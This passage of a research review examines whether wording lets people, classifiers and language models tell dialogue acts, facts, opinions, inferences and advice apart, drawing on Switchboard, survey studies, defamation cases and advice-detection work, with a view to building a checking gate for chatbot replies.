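Most of the early measurements come from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls between strangers chatting about a general topic. In 1997, eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 of the calls, which contained about 205,000 utterances. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues describe the 42 labels, called dialogue acts, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*. They include speech acts such as statements and apologies, and signals that keep a conversation going, such as "uh-huh". The students agreed on 84% of labels (kappa 0.80).

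Stolcke and colleagues built a program that learned which three-word sequences were typical of each label and which labels tend to follow which. With an accurate transcript, it chose the right label for 71% of utterances, compared with 35% for always guessing "statement". Later programs did better. *Improved Dynamic Memory Network for Dialogue Act Classification with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports 81.5%, and Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, cite 85% as the best result up to then.

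A program that matches the students' labels 85% of the time agrees with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But it could learn their habits from nearly 200,000 examples, so this doesn't make it as good a judge of conversation as a person. The 85% also assumes that somebody has already divided the conversation into units, as Żelasko and colleagues point out. A gate would have to make those divisions itself, including inside sentences such as "Take it with food, because it can irritate the stomach".

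Words are a strong clue to some of the acts. In Switchboard, 92.4% of the "uh-huh"s are signals to keep talking, and 88.4% of the utterances that begin with "do you" are yes-or-no questions. But the designers wanted to improve speech recognition, which they acknowledge biased them towards categories with distinctive words or grammar. Surface cues may therefore be less useful with labels chosen for a gate than they are in Switchboard.

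Its overall accuracy also barely reflects how well it recognizes advice. The label for getting somebody to act, with the example "Why don't you go first", covers 0.4% of utterances, so a program that missed every one would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

Switchboard has separate labels for statements and opinions, which Searle's classes do not. The designers separated them because people often answer an opinion with another opinion but tend to answer a statement with "uh-huh". They did not base the distinction on whether evidence could settle the matter, so some inferences are labeled statements and others opinions. A speaker's guess that a cat is "probably, oh, a good two years old" counts as a statement. In an extract printed in *Deep Dialog Act Recognition using Multiple Token, Segment, and Context Information Representations* (2018), "I think, because I was a young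 fellow", which seems to be a guess at a reason, counts as an opinion.

Wording only partly separates opinions from statements. Stolcke and colleagues note that opinions often include hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". But the opinion "Well, rabbits are darling" has no hedge, and the guess about the cat has one even though it is labeled a statement. Some researchers merge the two labels into a single class that covers 49% of the collection. Merging them makes tagging easier because the tagger no longer has to tell them apart, but a gate needs that distinction.

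### Few labels or many

Recent studies with language models show how much the number of labels matters. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label sentences with 51 speech acts so they could predict when online discussions would turn hostile. To check the labels, one author labelled 85 sentences from 30 comments by hand and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.53. When the researchers merged the 51 labels into five broad categories close to Searle's, kappa rose to 0.88.

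Agreement rises because the detailed labels are merged into broader ones. If a person labels a sentence as a suggestion and the model labels it as an order, they disagree on the detailed scheme but agree that it is a directive. This kind of error matters only if a gate has to treat advice differently from orders, rather than just find directives.

The check was also small and somewhat favoured the model, because the author used the model's own instructions as a guide. Their agreement therefore partly reflects shared rules. Those instructions told the model to look for sarcasm and hidden aggression. One comment begins "Yeah, you're right, you should definitely be able to redefine terms" and continues in the same tone. The model labelled it as disagreeing and criticising, whereas a word search would have found agreement, advice and certainty. But the model needed about seven seconds per comment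 on two data-centre chips, and Yuan and colleagues warn that language models still can't reliably recognise indirect intentions.

A small set of labels can also work well in teaching. In *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, He and Xu (2025) asked GPT-4 to sort tutors' replies in Italian lessons into questions, hints, corrections and confirmations. It was right 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. The reference labels are an unusually reliable record of intention because the people playing the tutors labelled their own replies as they wrote them. But the test had only 80 replies, 20 of each kind, so chance could move the result by about nine points in either direction. He and Xu also picked the best of five set-ups on the same 80 replies, so the 80% figure is slightly optimistic.

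Accuracy falls when there are 40 or more labels. Qamar, Tong and Huang (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, note that earlier systems passed 90% when they sorted utterances from meetings under five labels. With 50 labels, the best system reached 67%. Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, used 56 labels on 8,250 utterances from 33 sessions in which clinicians tested patients' memory and reasoning. Both teams compared small models trained on labelled examples from the same collection with larger models that had no such training. The table gives each group's best accuracy using text alone.

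| | Telephone calls, 43 labels | Meetings, 50 labels | Clinical tests, 56 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the collection | 81% | 67% | 68% |
| Larger model without that training | 40% | 31% | 48% |

The gap between the two clinical figures is approximate because they come from overlapping but different sets of utterances. Accuracy also doesn't show how badly the models did on rare acts. No model exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.27 on the clinical sessions, even with training.

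In most of the clinical errors, the model confused related acts. When a model mislabelled an elaboration, it chose the general label "statement" 73.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for utterances that defended or explained something. So the models usually detected that somebody was stating something, but not that the person was giving a reason. This is a serious problem for a gate that has to find inferences and check the reasons behind them.

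People find this distinction hard too. Three doctoral students who labelled every clinical utterance reached a kappa of 0.46 overall, with 0.86 for negative answers but only 0.20 for defending and explaining. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*, Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) removed "explain" from their labels because annotators had trouble distinguishing it from "inform" and "clarify". Two people then reached a kappa of 0.84 on the remaining 15 labels. Explaining isn't the same as inferring, but both connect a claim to a reason, and agreement improved partly because annotators no longer had to identify that connection.

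Informing should be easier to tell apart from directing, and this is the only one of Searle's distinctions that isolates advice. Vasselli and colleagues had GPT-4o sort turns from everyday conversations into four classes. Its F1 was 0.92 for informing and 0.94 for questions, which together made up 88% of turns, but only 0.63 for directives and 0.64 for commissives. The macro-F1 works out to 0.78, but a gate built to catch advice would depend on the directive score. *WHoW* (2024), a study of how moderators guide debates and discussions, found that GPT-4o's most common error was confusing giving information with giving instructions.

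None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well do better on directives. But better models can't do much about labels that people disagree on.

Most of the test material is also human conversation, which differs from chatbot replies. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (2025) used a BERT tagger on replies from models and people and found clearly different mixes of acts. Precision depends on that mix, so a figure from telephone calls won't hold for a chatbot. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) applied two GPT-4o taggers to the replies of customer-service models. The taggers were first tested on existing collections of labelled dialogues, where their F1 scores, pooled over all acts, were 0.77 and 0.75. Those scores don't measure how often the taggers were right about the models' own replies.

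### How much the preceding turns add

The guest's remark about the cold is a request only in the right situation, so a tagger that sees the earlier conversation should do better. Stolcke and colleagues measured this by giving their program more information step by step:

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words of the utterance | 54.3% |
| Words, plus how common each label is | 68.2% |
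| Also which label tends to follow which | 70.6% |
| Also which label tends to follow each pair of labels | 71.0% |

Knowing which acts tend to follow which added only 2.8 points. It helps mainly with utterances such as "yeah", which is an answer after a question but agreement after an opinion. Knowing each label's frequency added almost 14 points, but a gate would lose part of that gain in a service where advice was more or less common than in its training data.

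The program used only the labels of neighbouring utterances, though, and an average over all acts can hide large gains for a few. Żelasko and colleagues compared models given one speaker's turn at a time with models given long stretches of the conversation. The longer context helped with many acts, especially those that were rare in the training data. Advice is rare in Switchboard, so this result is encouraging for a gate.

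He and Xu varied the context directly. They gave GPT-4 the tutor's reply alone, then with the student's previous message, then with the tutor's message before that as well. With their most detailed instructions, the scores were:

| Context | F1 for hints | F1 for questions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| One preceding turn | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Two preceding turns | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

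Context made the largest difference for hints. Grammar usually identifies a question, but a hint may look like any other information unless the reader knows the student is stuck. With only 20 replies of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance. More context didn't always help. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, averaged 0.51 with the reply alone, 0.63 with one preceding turn and 0.57 with two. He and Xu suggest the extra text may have distracted it.

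A model can also fail to use earlier turns that are in its context. Qamar and colleagues gave people and models the preceding utterances from meetings and asked which ones belonged to the same exchange as the current utterance. Two people with no training found exactly the right set 79% of the time. LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4 did so 14% to 16% of the time, and in a related test LLaMA became less accurate as the relevant utterances got further away. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Distance matters for a gate that checks whether advice fits the patient, because the user may have mentioned a kidney problem twenty messages before the chatbot recommends a tablet.

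## Can wording separate fact from opinion and from inference?

Sorting sentences by speech act leaves facts, inferences and opinions together, because all three are assertions. A gate that sends each to the right check has to separate them some other way. Software usually learns to do this from labels that people supply, so it matters how well people can tell them apart.

### How well people sort facts from opinions

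For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,035 US adults in early 2018. Respondents labelled five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline cases as either factual or opinion. The question reminded them that a factual statement could be inaccurate, so that they wouldn't label statements factual just because they believed them. Most people got at least three of the five right in each set, but random guessing would achieve that half the time on either set.

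In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) reused the ten clear statements in a 2019 survey of 2,500 people and added two of their own. The average score on the shared statements was 69% in 2018 and 65% in 2019. The table shows how many people labelled some of the statements correctly.

| Statement (shortened) | Type | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world | Fact | 76% | 78% |
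| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid are the largest part of the federal budget | Fact | 57% | 51% |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 69% | 58% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80% | 73% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Fact (false) | not asked | 26% |

None of the statements begins with "I think" or "in my view". In both surveys, the opinion that people recognised most often contains "should", though it is also about abortion, a subject on which people are well known to disagree. Superlatives don't distinguish facts from opinions, because a statistician could check "highest" and "largest" in these statements but not "greatest".

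About three-quarters of people failed to label the false statement about the Earth's age as factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of them thought people who say such things are wrong but entitled to their opinion. If annotators did the same, their labels would train a gate to treat false claims as opinions and exempt them from fact-checking.

Politics affected the answers too. In Pew Research Center's survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual. For the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential to the economy, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans chose "factual". People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it.

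Mettler and Mondak estimated how much of the error was partisan. They scored accuracy as the number of right answers minus wrong ones, divided by 12, so nine right answers gave a score of 0.5. The 46% of people with six or fewer right answers scored zero. They measured partisan error similarly, by counting answers that treated claims favouring a person's own party as facts and claims favouring the other party as opinions. On average, accuracy made up 27% of the total, partisan error 28% and other errors 45%. People who knew more about politics made fewer of the other errors but about as many partisan ones.

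Some of the partisan answers may be insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair (2025) ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They asked some participants whether a statement was accurate, or whether they agreed with it, before asking whether it was fact or opinion. This shrank the gap between political opponents. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap by 50% to 60% in the United States and by about 30% in Israel. But participants did not become significantly more accurate overall at telling fact from opinion. Asking annotators for their own view first could therefore make their labels less partisan, but it probably wouldn't make them more accurate.

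One of the two borderline statements is a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, so it counts as an inference here. The survey offered only "factual" and "opinion", and most people chose "opinion". A program trained only on two-way labels like these can't learn to recognise inferences.

### Marked and unmarked opinions

Explicit opinions contain markers such as "in my view" or an evaluative adjective like "amazing". Readers notice these markers, but how strongly they react depends on where the markers appear.

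Kaiser and Wang (2020), in *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, showed 36 people different versions of the same information and asked them to rate each from 1 (fact) to 6 (opinion). One version was "The amazing orchestra included five prize-winning violinists." Another put the adjective in a separate clause ("The orchestra, which was amazing, included..."), and another put it in a separate sentence ("The orchestra was amazing."). Readers were told to rate a text as opinion if it contained any opinion, so all three versions should have scored the same. But they rated the text as significantly more factual when "amazing" came directly before the noun.

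Kaiser and Wang's explanation is that "the amazing orchestra" presents the orchestra's quality as something the reader already accepts. They found the same pattern with milder adjectives such as "wide", but not with objective ones such as "wooden". In another experiment, reported in Vox's *Subjectivity in news posts on Facebook does not enhance credibility*, a researcher planted subjective cues in news posts and found that many readers missed them.

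Words can also make a fact look like an opinion. Chuey, Luo and Markman (2023), in *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity*, invented headlines such as "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets". Other versions replaced "believe" with "know" or gave only the claim about tortoises. Each reader saw one version and rated whether the popularity of tortoises was a matter of fact or of opinion. Ratings leaned furthest towards fact when the headline gave only the claim, and furthest towards opinion when it used "believe" or "think".

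Sales figures could settle whether tortoises are becoming more popular, whichever verb the headline uses. In four of the six studies, including two with headlines about climate change, each reader rated only the claim's truth or only its objectivity, meaning whether it had a true answer at all. In those studies, the verb had little effect on truth ratings but still changed objectivity ratings. If annotators react the same way, a program trained on their labels will learn that "believe" signals opinion, and it will score well because the test labels contain the same mistake.

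An implicit opinion has no wording that marks it as one. A chatbot comparing two painkillers might list three side effects of one and none of the other. Every sentence could pass a fact-check, but the reader would still learn which drug to avoid. The opinion lies in the selection, and a program that reads one sentence at a time can't detect what the reply left out. Comparisons can also imply an opinion. "Ibuprofen has caused more deaths than shark attacks" may well be true, but shark attacks kill too few people to be a useful measure of a drug's risk. A metaphor is visible in the text, but its words may be ones that normally state facts. "Ibuprofen is a sledgehammer" expresses an opinion without an evaluative adjective.

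### Adding a word list to a neural network

In *HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024*, Casanova, Chanson and colleagues (2024) measured how much a word list adds to a model that reads the whole sentence. Their list, VAGO, had 1,614 English entries at the time. Of these, 1,500 are words such as "beautiful" and "good", which people judge on several dimensions at once. Another 57 are words such as "tall", which have only one dimension but no agreed threshold. Only 13 entries explicitly mark a personal view, including "I", "of course" and the exclamation mark.

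VAGO's subjectivity score is the number of words it treats as subjective divided by the length of the sentence. The remaining entries, such as "approximately" and "some", are vague, but VAGO treats them as objective, along with names, dates and numbers. It also has rules for cancelling a match, so "tall" doesn't count in "Mary is 180cm tall", and nothing inside quotation marks counts as subjective.

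The score can go wrong even when every word is on the right list. "I took two tablets at noon" is a factual claim, but it scores 1 out of 6, or 0.17, because it contains "I". If "amazing" is the only listed word in the orchestra sentences, "The amazing orchestra included five prize-winning violinists" scores 1 out of 7, or 0.14. The longer sentence with "which was amazing" scores only 1 out of 9, or 0.11, although Kaiser and Wang's readers found it more subjective.

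Casanova and colleagues fed the scores into RoBERTa, the model that Ningrum and colleagues had used for scientific uncertainty, after training it to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. They also tried adding a model that represents the general meaning of a sentence. These are the results on their English development data:

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 0.786 |
| RoBERTa and sentence-meaning model | 0.803 |
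| RoBERTa and VAGO scores | 0.817 |
| All three | 0.817 |

The word list raised RoBERTa's score by about three points, or by one and a half when the system already included the sentence-meaning model. Casanova and colleagues chose each system's cut-off using the same sentences they scored it on, so differences this small may not appear on other sentences. On the competition's test sentences, the full system scored 0.744 and came first among 15 teams. Its F1 for subjective sentences was only 0.60, compared with 0.83 in development. A gate that relied on it to find opinions would have made far more mistakes than one would expect from the development figures.

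The experiment didn't test VAGO by itself, so it doesn't show how well a word list would work alone. The neural networks are also small and old by now, and a larger model may already have learned whatever VAGO added.

### Looking for something to check

A program can check whether a sentence contains anything a fact-checker could verify, rather than whether it is an opinion. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *AFaCTA* because earlier collections of labelled claims are inconsistent, with some excluding every opinion and another including opinions "with social impact". They object to excluding every opinion because "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" can do as much harm as the same claim without "I believe".

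Many of the sentences they examined mix fact and opinion. A US governor said, "We are tackling other needed projects", and gave the widening of a highway as an example. Anyone can check whether the state is widening the road, but whether the project is "needed" is a judgement. "Needed" also comes before its noun, where Kaiser and Wang's readers were least likely to treat such words as opinion.

AFaCTA uses a language model to decide whether a sentence contains a verifiable fact. It works like this:

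1. The model answers directly, without explaining its reasoning. This counts as one vote.
2. It separates the objective and subjective parts of the sentence, considers whether the factual part is verifiable and then answers. This is another vote.
3. It argues that the sentence contains something verifiable, and then that it doesn't. The model judges this debate twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, and each judgement counts as half a vote.
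4. The sentence is a factual claim if it has more than 1.5 of the 3 votes.

Ni and colleagues consider "MIT is a good university" less verifiable than a claim about MIT's place in a named ranking. If the direct answer were yes, the detailed analysis resulted in a no, and the other two judgements were one yes and one no, the sentence would get 1.5 votes and would not count as a factual claim.

When all the steps agreed, the GPT-4 version was much more accurate than human experts, but when they disagreed, it did worse than the experts. Ni and colleagues suggest accepting the unanimous labels and sending the rest to people, which would save about half of the experts' time. A gate could also send uncertain cases to people.

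Checkability isn't clear-cut either. Two experts who labelled 816 sentences from political speeches reached a kappa of 0.69 before they discussed their disagreements, and 0.58 on a smaller set of tweets about COVID-19. They disagreed mainly about sentences too vague to show what evidence would count.

### "In my opinion" in court

For decades, US courts have heard people argue that a damaging statement was only an opinion. The leading case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1990), began with a brawl at a high-school wrestling match in Ohio. The state's athletic association suspended the team, which Milkovich coached, but a court overturned the suspension. A sports columnist then wrote that anyone at the match "knows in his heart that Milkovich and Scott lied at the hearing" after swearing to tell the truth. Scott was the school superintendent.

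The Ohio courts treated the column as protected opinion, partly because readers expect exaggeration on a sports page. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that they know facts showing that Jones lied. The sentence can hurt Jones as much as "Jones is a liar". If the opening words were enough to protect the speaker, anyone could avoid liability for an accusation by adding "I think".

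The Court asked instead whether a statement on a matter of public concern could be proved false, at least when the defendant is a news organisation. The accusation against Milkovich met that test because a court could compare what he told the athletic association with what he later said under oath. The Court said a speaker would not be liable for the opinion that a mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin". Both statements can begin with "In my opinion", so the phrase doesn't distinguish them.

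Courts also ask whether a reasonable reader would take the words as a statement of fact. In an earlier case, a newspaper had reported that people at public meetings called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". Blackmail is a crime, so a program that looked for accusations would probably flag the word. But the Supreme Court held that even a careless reader would have understood from the rest of the report that the word was an exaggerated way of giving the opinion that the developer was unreasonable.

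The justices in *Milkovich* had the whole column in front of them and largely agreed about the law, but two dissented over how to classify the column's accusation. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wrote that courts should consider the type of language, its meaning in context, whether the statement is verifiable and the wider circumstances. He pointed out that the columnist had attended the match and the association's hearing but not the court hearing, and that the column switched to words such as "apparently" when it reached the court hearing. He concluded that readers would recognise the accusation as a guess. The majority found that neither the language nor the general tone of the column cancelled the impression of a serious accusation.

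A newer case shows that circumstances can outweigh wording. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), a Georgia court ruled that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. The journalist knew that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen repeated warnings and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's cut-off date.

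A company that relied on "I think" or a standing disclaimer to keep its chatbot's accusations out of court would still be taking a considerable risk. The court also found that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages, so he would have lost anyway. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court's reasoning may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. In July 2026 Google failed to escape a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026).

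### When an inference looks like a fact

Brennan's dissent also gives an example of a recognisable inference. A speaker explains that Jones has just given his age as 25, that he looks 16 and that they have never met before, then says, "I think Jones lied about his age just now." The listener knows what the accusation rests on and can judge whether it follows. If the speaker says only "Jones lied about his age", the listener can't tell whether the speaker is guessing from Jones's face or has seen his birth certificate, and the two cases would need different checks.

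Adding "I think" or "must" doesn't fully separate fact from opinion and inference. Brennan borrows an example from a legal handbook in which someone writes that a neighbour "must be an alcoholic". On its own, the sentence suggests that the writer knows more than they are saying. The impression changes if the writer first explains that they have seen the man only twice in six months, sitting in his backyard with a drink in his hand. "Must" marks an inference in both versions, but a gate can check that inference only if the explanation is included.

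Labelling schemes often have no category for inferences. Ni and colleagues define an opinion as a judgement based on facts, an attempt to draw a reasonable conclusion from evidence. "Your fever is probably viral" would fit that definition, although a lab test could show it to be wrong. A program trained on such labels might do well on its own test and still group inferences with matters of taste.

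Argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, uses finer labels. A common set distinguishes facts, testimony, values and policies:

| Label | Example | Claim type here |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ibuprofen lowers fever. | Factual |
| Testimony | Ibuprofen upset my stomach. | Factual, about the speaker |
| Value | Ibuprofen is the nicer drug. | Opinion |
| Policy | Pharmacies should sell smaller packs. | Closest to advisory |

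These labels separate opinions from facts better than a two-way scheme does, but they leave out inferences. Whether a sentence is an inference depends on how it relates to other sentences. "Your fever is viral" is a conclusion when it follows "You also have a cough", and a premise when the next sentence is "So antibiotics won't help." To find inferences, a program has to identify which sentences support which, as well as label each one.

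In medical research, a sentence's wording can mislead readers about whether it reports an observation or an inference. Researchers have built classifiers that grade the conclusions of medical abstracts by how strongly they claim a cause, from "is associated with" to "may cause" and "causes". Suppose a study followed 10,000 people and found more stomach bleeding among those who took ibuprofen. "Ibuprofen use was associated with stomach bleeding" reports what the researchers observed in that group. "Ibuprofen causes stomach bleeding" is an inference, because the people who took it may also have been older or taken other drugs. A gate that treated "causes" as a sign of fact and "associated" as a sign of a guess would mislabel both sentences.

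If the study had instead randomly assigned people to ibuprofen or a placebo, "causes" would be much better supported. The classifier would give the sentence the same grade either way, because it grades the claim's strength, not the study's design. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with press releases, proposes that writers normally use "may cause" for correlational evidence and "can cause" or a direct statement for experiments. The trial found that some writers already do this unprompted. If everyone did, readers could tell from the verb what kind of study lay behind a claim. A gate could use the same clue only if the model writing the reply also followed the convention.

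Connecting words are more useful when the reply states its premises. "You have a cough and a runny nose, which suggests a virus" gives a gate the grounds and the conclusion, so the gate can check whether the user mentioned those symptoms and whether they point to a virus. "Therefore" and "so" often help in the same way. These words show how the reply presents its reasoning, but not whether the model reached the conclusion that way. They also don't determine the type of the conclusion, which is advice in "You have kidney disease, therefore avoid ibuprofen".

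Other connecting words are ambiguous. "Since" introduces a reason in "It's probably viral, since you have a cough" but a time in "Your fever has fallen since you took the tablet." The second sentence reports only the order of two events, which thermometer readings could confirm, but most readers will still conclude that the tablet worked.

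## Can advice be recognised by its wording?

Of the four claim types, advice comes closest to having its own wording. English has the imperative, as in "Take ibuprofen with food", and stock phrases such as "you should" and "I'd recommend". A program that searched for these would catch a good deal of advice. But people also use these forms for other purposes, and they often give advice without them.

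### From hints to instructions

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories about the same research, to find out where exaggeration starts. They had to decide what counts as advice, and they graded the most explicit advice in each document on a four-level scale. The right-hand column below adds invented examples.

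| Level | Example from the study | Example about ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | | Ibuprofen comes as tablets and as a gel. |
| Implicit | Mid-late childhood "may be the best bet for childhood obesity prevention" | People who take ibuprofen with food get fewer stomach aches. |
| Explicit, but not to the reader | Pulse oximetry screening "should be incorporated into everyday clinical practice" | Pharmacists should tell patients to take ibuprofen with food. |
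| Explicit, to the reader or the public | "Children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water" | Take ibuprofen with food. |

The study's examples for the two explicit levels both use "should be" followed by a participle, and neither contains "you". They differ in who can act on them, which a program can't detect from the verb. Hospitals decide whether to screen patients with pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, while any parent can give a child a glass of water.

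Implicit advice may contain no advisory wording. Another of the study's examples is that exercising with a best friend "increases the chance of a child keeping fit and active". This is a causal claim that a trial could refute, like "Ibuprofen lowers fever", but it also works as a hint because most parents want their children to be fit. Many health findings could count as implicit advice for the same reason, so someone has to judge how strongly a text suggests an action. The study's coders seem to have done this consistently. Where two of them coded the same document, their mean kappa was 0.88, though that average also covers other features, such as causal claims.

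In 40% of university press releases about research, the advice was more direct or explicit than in the paper. A chatbot that explains a paper to a patient does a similar job to a press officer, so it too might turn a researcher's hint into an instruction.

The scale doesn't separate general advice from tailored advice, as OpenAI's usage policy does.

### Questions, conditions and stories

Press releases are formal, but *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies how people advise each other in ordinary language. It uses replies from two Reddit forums, one for parents and one for general problems. Paid workers read each question with its replies and highlighted the parts that gave advice, including indirect advice. The collection has 18,456 sentences from 684 discussions.

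Fewer than 40% of the sentences were advice, although every discussion began with someone asking for it. Many of the others wished the person luck, expressed sympathy or gave reasons for the advice. One reply recommended woodworking and then added that it is fun and frustrating, which supports the recommendation but isn't itself advice. A gate that labelled whole replies as advice would send all these other sentences to the wrong check.

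The advice itself came in many forms:

- a command: "Figure out why they like them"
- a question: "Have you tried a calm spray?"
- a condition: "If he doesn't want therapy, maybe an antidepressant would help"
- a piece of information: "having a late period is very normal"
- a story: "I took my meds the whole time"

The story was a reply to someone who had asked about parenting with a history of depression. Under the argument-mining labels described earlier, it would count as testimony because it reports what the speaker did. But here it also serves as advice to stay on medication. Govindarajan and colleagues point out that if the question had been different, the same story could have supported a piece of advice without being advice itself.

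In a sample of 213 advice sentences that the researchers analysed by hand, personal stories made up 16% of those from the parents' forum and 6% of those from the general forum. Within the general forum, they made up 18% of the advice in discussions of mental health but none in those about careers or friendships. These shares are rough because they come from only 13 discussions. Still, a search for commands and "should" would miss most advice given as a story, and would miss more of it on sensitive subjects than on practical ones.

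The researchers also ranked the words most typical of advice. For the parents' forum, the top 30 don't include "should", but they do include "if", "might", "need" and "can", which could signal advice anywhere. They also include "book", "diaper" and "baby", which only reflect what parents talk about. A program trained on this forum would learn both kinds of word, but the second kind wouldn't help it recognise advice about pensions.

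BERT identified advice much more accurately than a program with hand-written rules. It had learned some of the rules that linguists had proposed, but it was less accurate on stories. It also did worse on the parents' forum than on the general one, even though the general forum covers more subjects.

People also found the task hard. Members of the research team independently labelled 313 of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.53 for the parents' forum and 0.57 for the general one, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The paid workers' combined labels agreed with the settled labels at 0.67 and 0.68.

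### Suggestion mining

Software for finding advice was first developed because companies wanted to extract customers' suggestions from reviews and forums, a task researchers call suggestion mining. *Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2021) reports that earlier programs relied on hand-written language rules, often designed for a single subject, and that later ones learned from labelled examples.

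In 2019 SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, held a contest on suggestion mining. It used sentences from a forum for software suggestions and from hotel reviews, and a program based on BERT beat the other approaches. The contest counted only explicit suggestions, which a reader could recognise without context. That definition suits a search for wording because it excludes advice that wording doesn't reveal, such as the story about taking medication or "having a late period is very normal".

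The definition is also too broad for a gate meant to detect advice. Govindarajan and colleagues note that telling someone to try the food at an Italian restaurant may be a tip rather than advice. A customer who writes "You should add a dark mode" is making a suggestion to a company, and no professional rule applies to the suggestion. Both the tip and the suggestion use "you should", as does the medical advice "You should stop taking the tablets".

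### Recommendations in medical papers

Medical papers are a more favourable setting for a program. Li and colleagues took 6,000 sentences from the conclusions of abstracts and sorted them into three classes:

- *Strong advice* makes a straightforward recommendation, as in "Nurses should assess patient decision-making styles".
- *Weak advice* hints that a practice needs to change or that an option exists. One example is a sentence saying that teenagers with certain risk factors "may need careful clinical screening".
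- *No advice* covers background, results, limitations and suggestions for future studies.

Two annotators labelled a trial batch of 100 sentences with an agreement of 0.86 (kappa), far above the figures for Reddit. Researchers tend to phrase their conclusions in a few standard ways, which probably makes the labelling easier for both people and software.

The team compared three programs. The simplest, a support vector machine, used only the individual words and pairs of neighbouring words in each sentence. BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on biomedical text, processed the whole sentence. The last two rows of the table merge weak and strong advice and are derived from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report.

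| | Words and word pairs | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, three classes | 0.833 | 0.918 | 0.933 |
| Advice labelled as "no advice" | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| Other sentences labelled as advice | 7% | 6% | 5% |

A classifier using only words and word pairs, trained on thousands of labelled sentences from one genre, found about four-fifths of the advice and raised few false alarms. This is an unusually direct measurement of how well vocabulary alone can identify advice. Using the whole sentence helped mainly by finding advice that this classifier had missed.

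BioBERT's remaining mistakes include sentences that look like health advice but aren't, such as "Knowledge of molecular factors is necessary." Another begins "Further investigations should address" and goes on to name a research topic. It contains "should" and is arguably a directive in Searle's sense, but it isn't health advice because it calls for more studies rather than a change in what patients or doctors do.

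Li and colleagues then ran BioBERT on medical abstracts without separate headings and on the discussion sections of full papers. Macro-F1 fell by 12 to 13 points, but the rest of the table, again partly calculated from their figures, changes how that drop should be interpreted.

| | Conclusions (training text) | Abstracts without headings | Discussion sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5,982 | 934 | 3,932 |
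| Share that give advice | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.933 | 0.801 | 0.815 |
| Other sentences labelled as advice | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Precision for advice of either strength | 93% | 55% | 61% |

BioBERT wrongly flagged about the same share of ordinary sentences everywhere, so precision fell mostly because advice was rarer. Li and colleagues trace most of the false alarms to sentences about background, motivation and earlier studies, which are worded much like advice.

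Simple clues restored much of the precision. Advice in an abstract comes near the end, so ignoring the first half raised macro-F1 to 0.923. That wouldn't work for discussion sections, where 29% of the advice is in the first half. For those, the team retrained BioBERT with sentences from discussions and added inputs showing whether each sentence came from a discussion, cited another study or used the past tense. Together these changes raised macro-F1 to 0.907.

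Citations and the past tense can help a detector rule out sentences that don't give a journal article's own advice. A citation often means that the advice comes from somebody else, and authors recommend what to do next, not what they have already done. For example, "We took great care to ensure adequate training" describes how a study went. On Reddit, however, "I took my meds the whole time" is also in the past tense but does give advice. Excluding past-tense sentences would therefore make a detector more accurate on journal articles but cause it to miss more of the advice that people give through stories.

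### Health advice from language models

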